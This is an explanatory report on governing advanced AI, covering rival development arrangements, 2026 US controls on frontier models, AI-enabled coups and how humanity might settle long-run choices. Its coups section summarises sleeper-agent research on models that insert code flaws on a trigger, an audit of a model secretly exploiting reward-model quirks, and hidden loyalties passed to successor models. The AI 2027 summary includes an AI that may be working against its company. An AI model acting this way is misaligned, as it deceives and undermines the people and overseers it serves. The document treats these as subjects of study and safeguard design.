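Others would still start with the United Nations. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a treaty body that borrows from CERN, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The body could include China from the start, which would reduce racing more than any Western coalition would, but it would have to survive the kind of dispute between great powers that ended the Baruch Plan.

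The table gives a rough comparison of the four arrangements.

| | Competing companies | One national project | Coalition of states | Global body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Strong, unless a government restrains it | None at home, perhaps more with China | Little between members, perhaps more with outsiders | Least, if both superpowers join |
| Security against theft | Several targets with uneven protection | One very attractive target with state protection | State protection, but more countries with access | Hardest, because rivals are inside |
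| Safety effort | Pressure to cut corners, but rivals expose faults | Leaders can order a pause if they want one | A large lead allows pauses, but decisions are slower | Can pause for everyone, but may deadlock |
| Concentration of power | Lowest, unless one company pulls ahead | Highest | Shared by a few governments | Widely shared, unless someone captures it |
| Legitimacy | Weak outside the companies' shareholders | One country's voters | Several countries' voters | Broadest, though many members are not democracies |
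| Feasibility | Exists now | Possible in a crisis | Needs American consent to real limits | Lowest |

### Control without ownership

A government can leave companies private and still gain much of the control that a national project would give it. The United States used four methods to do this in 2026.

The US government first used contracts as leverage over AI developers. When Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, this effectively barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the dispute was still before two federal courts in April.

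An executive order in June then asked companies to join a "voluntary framework" under which officials could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

The government then turned to export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reported that by 27 June the government had let some cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Anthropic, which had agreed to additional safeguards, announced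 that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison 2026). It began restoring access on 1 July. Cody thinks the order was hard to sustain because comparable AI remained available elsewhere.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations that federal officials had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, a decision the developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

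### Is this licensing?

The United States has no formal licensing system for AI. According to an analysis on the law site Just Security, the executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a basis in statute. The legal basis for the June directive is also doubtful. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but according to a Harvard Law Review essay, that rule is a strained fit for access to an AI model. The Biden administration had planned a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025.

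Critics judge the Trump administration's system by what companies can do in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and reports that the administration finalised its framework in August without publishing it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether a company may share a covered model with foreign governments.

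The critics are right about the effect. A company that has to withdraw a product when officials object, and delay the next one when they ask, needs their permission in practice. But a normal licensing system has published criteria, deadlines and appeals, and this one has none that the public can see. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

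Without published rules, it is hard to tell regulation from punishment. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may have been less worried about the model than keen to hurt a company they were feuding with. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are some evidence against this, since OpenAI had cooperated. Both motives could have played a part.

The June order also shows that having several companies doesn't guarantee several independent centres of power. The government stopped Anthropic's most advanced products within hours, and a president who could do the same to every developer would have much of the control that a single project would provide, with even less formal oversight. But the order restricted who could use the models, not what Anthropic's American staff could do with them. A government can therefore control sales tightly and still have little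 influence over the internal research that would drive an intelligence explosion.

### What the choice depends on

The best argument for a single project is that each additional one is another chance for disaster. Suppose three companies each build superintelligence and each has a 5 percent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does is about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for one project that takes the same care. A single project could also stop at the most dangerous moment without asking any Western rival to do the same. On these figures, merging would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of something equally bad, such as a permanent dictatorship, by more than nine percentage points. (The benefit would be much smaller if all three companies used similar methods and were likely to fail for the same reason.)

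The best argument for several centres of power is that people can correct most of a project's mistakes only while someone outside it is strong enough to object. Forethought asks what would make a single project obey even excellent rules from courts and parliaments once it had become far more powerful than they were. Rival developers and allied governments with their own chips could resist such a project even if it ignored the rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democracies and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

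People who accept both arguments can still disagree about the facts:

- **The main danger.** If misaligned AI is much more likely than a human dictatorship, fewer projects look better. If dictatorship is more likely, more projects do.
- **The leader's advantage.** If rivals can stay within a few months of the leader and remain able to resist it, several centres of power could survive an explosion. If the leader would pull away regardless, the world would end up with one centre anyway, and it would be better to settle who controls it beforehand.
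- **The government's ability.** A state that can secure and restrain several companies gets most of the benefits of a merger without the concentration of power.
- **China's response.** A merger that provoked an equal Chinese effort would gain little.
- **The strength of the safeguards.** Shutdown switches and divided models make a coalition much more attractive if they would work against a member with superintelligence.

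Nobody can settle most of these questions yet, which favours keeping the companies separate, because that choice is easier to reverse. A government could merge them later, and the speed of the June order suggests it could take charge of them quickly. Splitting up a project that already had superintelligence might be impossible. Aschenbrenner argues that a late takeover would be chaotic and that spies would have stolen the models by then. That is a strong reason for the government to start protecting the companies now, but it can do so without merging them.

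## How a small group could seize power

Keeping several AI companies separate helps only if nobody takes control of them all, and the safety of a joint project depends on whether the people who run it can be trusted. Under either arrangement, a president, a general or a chief executive might try to use advanced AI to take power illegally. Until now, anyone who tried to take power illegally needed many other people to go along with it.

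Rulers depend on soldiers to fight, officials to pass on orders, and workers to keep the banks and power stations running, and all of these people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence. If machines did the same jobs and obeyed whoever commanded them, a handful of people might be enough to seize power. People could also lose their influence gradually without anyone plotting against them, but a coup is deliberate and could be over in days.

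### Why coups have needed cooperation

In March 1920, troops loyal to the politician Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay out money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up within five days. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers to the parliament. The special forces commander later testified that the president had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order. The lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after it began.

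However, refusal often fails. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, and the army went in under other officers. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, and 227 succeeded. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations early, to appear to have already won. Plotters with an obedient machine army would have far fewer people to convince.

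History therefore supports the claim that plotters need cooperation and sometimes fail to get it. It offers no direct evidence about what happens when they don't need cooperation, because no army has ever been able to fight without people. How soon AI could replace enough soldiers and officials to remove that need is conjecture. The US government is adopting AI quickly. Its April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. But these counts don't show how many of the systems replaced somebody who could have refused an order.

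### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identify is AI that is openly loyal to a single person or office. Human officers who receive an illegal order each decide whether to obey it, but copies of the same model in effect make a single decision. If the developer has trained the model to refuse such orders, every copy will probably refuse, which would be a better check than people provide, but if the developer has trained it to obey its commander, probably none will. An intelligence explosion would increase the danger because governments afraid of falling behind a rival might put AI in charge of weapons before anyone had settled whose orders it should follow.

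Someone with access to an AI model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly served them while appearing to serve everyone. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, built a simple version of this by training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that a useful hidden loyalty would also survive, because helping with a political plot over many months is much harder than reacting to a date. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do much of the work of training their successors, so a secretly loyal system might pass its loyalty on, with few people reading the code closely enough to notice.

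The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Chan and colleagues point out that checks within governments and companies work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A few people with far better AI than their opponents could use it to plan, find legal loopholes or work out how to persuade key decision-makers. A fixed delay before release would give insiders a larger advantage as progress sped up.

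People in the AI industry have worried for years that a small group could seize power. In an email that became public in a lawsuit, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, shows how such a structure might come about without anyone intending it. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through an intelligence explosion. In the more hopeful of its two endings, AI stays under human control, but only a small committee holds that control. The scenario is a forecast, and its authors say they don't endorse many of the choices in it.

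In the AI 2027 scenario, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that OpenBrain's best system may be working against the company. The White House responds by amending an existing defence contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, so Congress never votes on it. The committee votes six to four to slow down. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The rivals' leaders cooperate in return for places in the new structure.

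The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve changes to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. The scenario doesn't make clear whether a single member can block a change. The committee's orders override those of any individual project leader. Members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everything anyone on the project asks the models, apart from consumer data. This stops a member from secretly getting an AI's help against the others.

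In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, some members think about seizing power anyway. An executive tells himself that he must act before the president makes the AI loyal to the presidency, while the president tells himself that nobody elected the executive. Each has the same motive as a state that attacks a rising rival, and both might prefer a deal that left neither in charge. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because the AI reasons in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty hard to hide.

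The second of these protections soon weakens. By February 2028 the project depends on a model whose reasoning people cannot fully follow. By April it has almost half a million AI researchers working at 40 times human speed, equivalent to nearly 20 million people. These systems have written most of the evidence that they are safe. The committee can still read every log, but it needs AI to interpret them.

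The public knows far less. The vice president describes the committee only as a group of experts, and nobody tells users that the model they receive in May has instructions to improve public opinion of AI. In principle, several outside bodies could still challenge the committee.

| Who | What they could do | What weakens them in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Pass a law that takes control of the AI | It is slow, and could do little if every AI system in the government and army opposed it |
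| Courts | Rule the arrangement illegal | They are slow, poorly informed and inclined to defer to the president |
| Voters | Elect a different president | They don't know how much power the committee has |
| Rival American companies | Supply equally good AI to the committee's opponents | The government has shut down their projects |
| Staff and dissenting members | Alert Congress or the press | The majority could remove them |

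Congress has a real chance against the committee only if the committee splits, because then neither side can turn all the AI systems against Congress. The committee splits over the 2028 election. Some members want the sitting government to have the AI's political advice, and others object. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because someone might otherwise go to the press. The scenario leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power or keeps it permanently.

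The story is most useful for showing how ordinary the early steps are, though it cannot show how likely any of this is. In it, a contract amendment, an existing emergency law and a deal with rival companies are enough to put about twenty people in charge, and disagreement among themselves is the main restraint on them afterwards.

### Making AI refuse

Law-following AI would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials provide. Developers would train their systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including a president, and governments would require this in every contract. These safeguards would have to be in place before AI controlled many weapons or did much police work. *AI 2027* adds that in a constitutional crisis where the law is unclear, military AI could follow its best reading of the law or stay out of the dispute.

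A president determined to seize power could try to make his orders legal. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has published a lecture warning that AI-related crises could justify wide emergency powers, because American courts have deferred to presidents in emergencies from the Civil War to the years after 9/11. A leader could also order today's AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. *AI 2027* suggests that this would probably not be illegal, so law-following systems might help only if the law banned secret changes to an AI system's loyalties and developers trained their systems to refuse to make them.

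Governments can also punish a developer whose AI refuses their requests. According to the website HumanXAI (2026), the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. If a rule bound only one company, the government would switch to another supplier.

Audits for hidden loyalties would check whether the training had worked as promised. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea by training a model to secretly exploit quirks in the systems that score AI answers. They then asked four teams to find the model's hidden aim. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Auditors therefore need access to the model and its training data, which developers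 would have to grant and legislators would probably have to require. The audits should start before AI trains its own successors, or auditors may have to rely on tools that a suspect system helped to build.

An executive could still hire friendly auditors or replace the model after the audit. Independent inspectors could detect a replacement by recording the model's digital fingerprint and checking it against the system in use. For a single national project, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal audits beyond normal government oversight, a risk team separate from the managers whose risks it measures, and a plan for responding to an internal power grab.

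### Letting others see and respond

If governments published the rules for their AI systems, people could see whose orders each system follows and what it must refuse. Congress would have to require publication before agencies automated sensitive work. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains that nobody should rely on AI companies to police how officials use their products, because government contracts often forbid the companies to keep any data, so they may not know. Officials could evade a publication rule by classifying the real instructions as secret. Inspectors with security clearance, who reported to Congress as well as the president, could compare the secret version with the public one.

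Giving every branch of government access to equally capable AI would prevent the president's staff from having much better systems than everyone else. Developers would have to supply Congress and the courts at the same time as the president's staff, under a law that took effect before the gap in capability grew large. A president could claim that national security required the other branches to use a weaker version. One answer is to let several branches use the strongest system under joint monitoring, without handing out copies of the model.

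Courts, legislatures and citizens also need capable AI that the executive doesn't control. Forethought notes that legislatures often lack the access and expertise to oversee government AI. They would have to pay for computing power and train staff well before an intelligence explosion, and universities, newspapers and opposition parties would need good systems too. A president could cut their funding or restrict their suppliers, much as the June 2026 export order made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Using several suppliers and running some models on their own computers would make this harder. But even a court with excellent AI would need others to enforce its ruling that a coup was illegal.

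### Redesigning checks and balances

These safeguards mostly add protections to existing institutions, but some legal scholars think the institutions themselves need new powers. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it. The LawAI lecture gives one reason. Today the government cannot pursue every offence, so prosecutors have to choose which to pursue, and their discretion limits presidential power. Automated surveillance and enforcement would remove the need to choose. A president could also use these systems against opponents, since most people break some minor rule.

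*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. The Senate already confirms senior officials, and the same logic applies to a system that could replace thousands of them. The law would be much easier to pass before any president had come to depend on such systems, because a president could veto it and Congress would then need two thirds of both houses to override the veto. Once it passed, an administration might call a new system a trial, or an upgrade to one that Congress had already approved, so the law would have to define what counts as a new deployment.

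*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a broader plan that treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. It traces how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four, and proposes a federal system in which each actor can check the others. It doesn't claim that AI is conscious or a legal person. The plan could help lawmakers notice power that existing categories leave out, such as an AI system's influence over what people know. It is less helpful against a coup, where the danger is that AI does exactly what one person wants. Treating the AI as a separate actor could then distract from the person giving the orders.

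### Whether rivals and institutions would prevent it

Power may stay spread out because rivals catch up. *AI 2027* assumed that one company would dominate in the United States, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It explores a variant of the scenario in which two rivals are only a month behind the leader.

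This is a good reason to worry less about a coup by a company's chief executive, but it is less reassuring about a head of state. A head of state already commands an army, while citizens with excellent AI models would still have no soldiers. A head of state also doesn't need better AI than every foreign rival, and having better AI than the country's own courts and opposition might be enough. A president could also close or take over the competing companies, as happens in *AI 2027*.

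Institutions may also resist. On 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon, which shows that an American court can still restrain the executive over AI. Coups are also rare in rich, long-established democracies. More often, elected leaders have weakened courts and the press gradually, as in Venezuela after 1999 and Hungary after 2010. This took years, partly because they had to find loyal people for thousands of posts. AI could shorten that search, but nobody knows by how much.

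A comment under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that a human attempt to seize power would make an AI takeover more likely. Plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. This is convincing for a coup that relies mainly on machines. People who might accept such a coup to prevent an AI takeover would then be making one more likely. Measures that stop people from misusing AI in this way would also protect against AI with aims of its own.

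The safeguards can cause problems in other emergencies. If Congress took four months to approve a defensive system, a cyberattack could do its damage first. AI that refused doubtful orders might refuse a lawful government that was trying to stop a real coup. Giving more people access to the strongest systems would give spies more targets and criminals more chances to misuse those systems. Congress could reduce the delay by approving narrow defensive uses in advance. It could also let officials use other systems for a few days in an emergency, and require a vote for longer use. This exception should not let officials change whom an AI system obeys, because a plotter could make that change permanent within those few days.

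## How humanity could decide what comes after

Even if nobody stages a coup, no war breaks out, and AI systems reliably do what people ask, someone still has to decide what to ask for. Superintelligence might cure most diseases and end poverty, which few people would oppose, but it would also raise questions that divide people deeply, such as who may settle other stars and whether digital minds may vote. The answers matter far more if nobody can change them later.

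### Why early choices could last

Nobody has yet controlled the future for long, because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could remove all these obstacles.

A dominant government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, give it command of the police and army, and store copies in many places. As the working system learned and changed, officials could reload an original copy to check that the working system's aims had stayed the same. They could also consult the original copy to settle disputes about what the constitution means.

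A ruler could also live on as software. A digital Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later rulers might not need to watch their citizens, because they could design new people who supported the regime. A free society could also get stuck with its moral views if each generation designed the next to share them.

Claims to new resources might last too. Sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time.

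MacAskill borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This definition covers rulers who could change course but never will, and it makes lock-in a matter of degree. MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the long-run future could be.

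### Why lock-in may be less likely than it looks

Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that something can live forever and still change. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it decays as programmers alter it and the systems around it. Permanent lock-in would also require one power to take over everywhere, which Hanson thinks plausible only in an extremely fast intelligence explosion. Even then, the winner would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

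The prospect of aliens arriving does little for people who live under a bad regime before then. The point about changing values is much stronger, because MacAskill's constitution depends on inspectors reliably reading an AI system's aims, which nobody can do yet. Space may also be harder to monopolise than it seems. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, in a paper listed on Forethought's *Our research* page, estimate about an 85 percent chance that growth in space would give the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and only about a 5 percent chance that it would enable a decisive strategic advantage.

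MacAskill replies that lock-in need not be complete from the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But longer periods alone would not be enough. If the government had a 10 percent chance of falling in each period, it would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved with each period, it would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. The argument therefore depends on a regime's power making it steadily more secure, which AI might do but earlier technologies did not.

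### Three groups and a hundred regions

Suppose people can reach 100 new regions of space, 20 of which contain simple alien life. Settlers (40 percent of the population) want to fill every region with people. Preservers (35 percent) want to leave every region alone. Pilgrims (25 percent) want their religious law to govern every region. Each region can serve only one of these aims.

Under majority vote, two groups must join forces to win. Settlers and Preservers could agree to take 50 regions each. Pilgrims could then offer Preservers 60 regions and keep 40, and Settlers could break up that deal by offering Pilgrims 50. Whatever the division, some pair of groups can do better by changing it. The result therefore depends on who writes the proposals and when the voting stops. If the last vote is permanent, its timing is decisive. If Settlers grew to more than half the population, they could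 take every region.

If each of the three groups has a veto, nothing changes until they all agree. Vetoes therefore favour those who prefer the status quo, in this case the Preservers.

In bargaining, each group compares an offer with what it would get if the talks failed. Suppose failure would start a scramble in which Settlers took 60 regions, Pilgrims took 20, Preservers got none, and fighting ruined the remaining 20. A deal would save those 20 regions. If every region were worth the same to each group, the standard solution, devised by the mathematician John Nash, would divide the saved regions equally among the three groups.

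Suppose instead that if the talks failed, the law would divide the regions by population and give each group its proportional share of the regions with life. Preservers would have 35 regions, 7 of them with life. If they valued a region with life ten times as much as one without, they could trade two lifeless regions for each of the other 13 regions with life, and all three groups would gain.

| Method | Settlers | Preservers | Pilgrims |
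|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, if the first deal holds | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Veto for each group | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bargaining to avoid a scramble | about 67 | about 7 | about 27 |
| Trading from shares based on population | 48 | 22, including all 20 with life | 30 |

The outcome if talks fail therefore matters at least as much as the talks themselves. Forethought suggests that nations could settle early on a default way to distribute future resources and promise to depart from it only with broad agreement.

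### Acting on what people would want

Counting votes takes people's present wishes as given, but those wishes may rest on mistakes. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, and then act where those wishes agree.

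A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so the majority would not always prevail. Yudkowsky also suggests that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. The system should become more cautious when wishes are hard to predict, contradict themselves, or would be hard to explain to the people who supposedly hold them. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic, it should stop safely instead of guessing.

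The system would first check whether the three groups would still disagree if they were better informed. Settlers might discover that they wanted plenty of room but not every region, and Pilgrims might decide that their faith didn't require ruling others. If Preservers still cared intensely about alien life and nobody else cared much about those 20 regions, the system would probably protect them. Where the disagreement was real, the system should not intervene, so it could narrow the dispute but would not decide who gets the other 80 regions.

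Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition as a starting procedure that could replace itself if humanity, on reflection, wanted something else. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, calls it far too difficult for a first attempt at superintelligence. It also describes a dilemma over whether people should check the system's plans. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system and looked at its plans, they might have rejected a future without glorious deaths in battle, but if they hadn't looked, a programming error could have destroyed them.

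Bargaining over the remaining disagreements can also go badly. One proposal starts from a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding the flaw. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, to an ordinary person. Ordinary people would rather get nothing than face the lottery, so the 1 percent could demand all the resources in return for doing no harm.

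The most basic difficulty is consent. Yudkowsky accepts that a human helper should respect a friend's disagreement once the friend has heard the argument. He thinks a superintelligence could predict people's wishes well enough to justify a different rule. But people told that their wiser selves had overruled them would have to take the system's word for it, and a dictator could make the same claim.

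### Waiting before deciding

Ord and MacAskill propose that people do the thinking themselves. In Ord's strategy, quoted in *What is existential security?*, humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then enters a "long reflection" on what is worth doing, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) collects suggested lengths for this reflection, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years.

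Humanity would lose little of the reachable universe by waiting. Galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, but Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that only about one part in five billion is lost each year, so a 10,000-year delay would lose about two millionths of the total. People alive today would lose much more if the delay also covered medicine, so it makes sense to limit it to irreversible choices.

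Under a long reflection, all 100 regions would stay empty while the three groups argued. That favours the Preservers, who would win outright if the reflection never ended. The reflection would also require an authority able to stop every Settler who has a rocket. Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to do this could cause the lock-in that the reflection is meant to prevent. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

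MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which society has to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. A reply in the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* attributes the dispute over the long reflection to Hanson's lack of interest in steering the future by present human values. That may explain some of his hostility, but anyone should worry about what an authority that enforced such institutions might do with its power.

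*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that humanity's future may not divide neatly into separate stages for safety and reflection. Governments will face irreversible choices throughout. A narrower long reflection seems more workable, in which governments postpone the choices that can wait, such as claims to distant stars, and set a date to review each delay.

### A promise made before anyone has won

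Bostrom's common good principle is less demanding. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, the principle is that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. It still allows private profit. In the book, Bostrom suggests that a company could keep its profits up to a very high limit, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above it with everyone.

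An interview published by the Future of Life Institute argues for adopting the principle now, before anyone has a strong selfish reason to break it. A reader of *Superintelligence 28* doubts this would be enough, since everyone would support the principle until they gained an advantage. A company that wrote profit-sharing into binding contracts early would at least make its promise harder to break.

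Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that fairness, and not just generosity, is a reason to share the benefits of superintelligence. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk of building it, so she should get part of the benefit. Sharing could also become very cheap. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, which takes about six doublings, 5 percent of its output could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. They think it matters most that the people in control are not completely selfish, because even a little generosity would then do a lot of good.

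The principle would stop Settlers from taking all 100 regions and giving nothing back, but it would not determine whether the division should be 67, 7 and 27 or 48, 22 and 30. Abundance helps people who want a comfortable life much more than it helps groups that each want all of space to follow their own ideals.

### Votes that expire

Democratic decisions don't require agreement on the ultimate good, and voters can correct mistakes if the decisions expire. Forethought suggests that delegates to its proposed constitutional convention use approval voting, supporting every option they find acceptable. Suppose the options were to give all 100 regions to a single group or to split them by population. Settlers might approve only the plan that gives them everything, so it would get 40 percent. Preservers and Pilgrims could both approve the split, which would win with at least 60 percent. This avoids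 some of the endless deal-making, though someone still has to choose the options on the ballot.

The assembly could then lease ten regions for 50 years, keep the other 90 in reserve, and require a new vote to renew each lease. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to change constitutions quickly during an intelligence explosion, and expiry dates would make such quick decisions less dangerous.

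Review works only if a later assembly can still reverse the decision. It could not bring back alien life that settlers had destroyed, and it might struggle to evict leaseholders who had grown powerful. Distance is an even bigger obstacle, since an order to leave would take 1,000 years to reach a region 1,000 light years away. Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, in another paper on Forethought's list, propose putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe to enforce a narrow set of rules. They acknowledge that this could cause lock-in, and that identical nightwatchmen could all fail in the same way. Time limits therefore suit decisions on Earth and in nearby space far better than the settlement of distant stars.

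### Who counts

All these methods require deciding whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would start with every living human, including small children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. According to Arbital, this is a simple boundary that most people could accept. It leaves out animals, the dead and possible aliens, but the system would include them if living people would, on reflection, want it to. A reader objects that other boundaries are just as natural, and that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and officials whose cooperation the project needs.

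Living people might also have terrible wishes. Yudkowsky imagines that 90 percent of humanity would, even on reflection, be happy to own artificial people as slaves. He suggests approving or rejecting the result based on what the project's contributors would want on reflection. If it were rejected, the system would try again, leaving out wishes that would lead people to ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. This might protect the artificial people, but it would also give the contributors a veto over humanity's wishes.

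Future people cannot vote, and if people alive today can design them, asking what they will want is partly circular, because the answer depends on how they are designed. Guardians could represent future people's interest in safety and in keeping options open without claiming to know their opinions.

Digital minds raise the opposite problem, because they could vote in enormous numbers. Suppose 2 billion of the 8 billion people in the example are Pilgrims. If digital copies had equal votes, the Pilgrims would need just over 4 billion copies of themselves to gain a majority. Bostrom and colleagues see three choices for a democracy: deny some people equal votes, restrict the creation of new people, or let the rich buy power by paying for copies.

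Under one proposal to limit the damage from copying digital minds, anyone who creates a new voter would share their own voting power with that voter. Copying would then add no voting power, but children in large families would have less voting power than only children. Hanson has suggested giving more votes to digital minds that run faster, which would discourage people from making many slow, cheap copies but would favour anyone who could afford fast computers.

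AI systems might also have interests but no vote. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally create minds that suffer, since training can involve huge numbers of temporary agents that cannot express distress. Protection from cruelty is easier to grant than a vote, because it would not let AI systems outvote others by being copied.

### What the public has said

The question of whether people consent to building superintelligence comes before whether they consent to any use of it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The institute also polled 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure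 combines people who would accept superintelligence under some conditions with people who would always refuse it.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports similar caution in surveys of American adults. In 2023, 63 percent supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. These results suggest that most Americans don't consent to an unrestricted race. They provide little evidence of how people would want to use a safe superintelligence, and Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity.

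### AI that helps people agree

Deliberation gives people time to learn and respond to each other before they decide, and AI could let far more people take part. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might support, the members criticised them, and the AI revised them. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views often moved closer together. The results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly.

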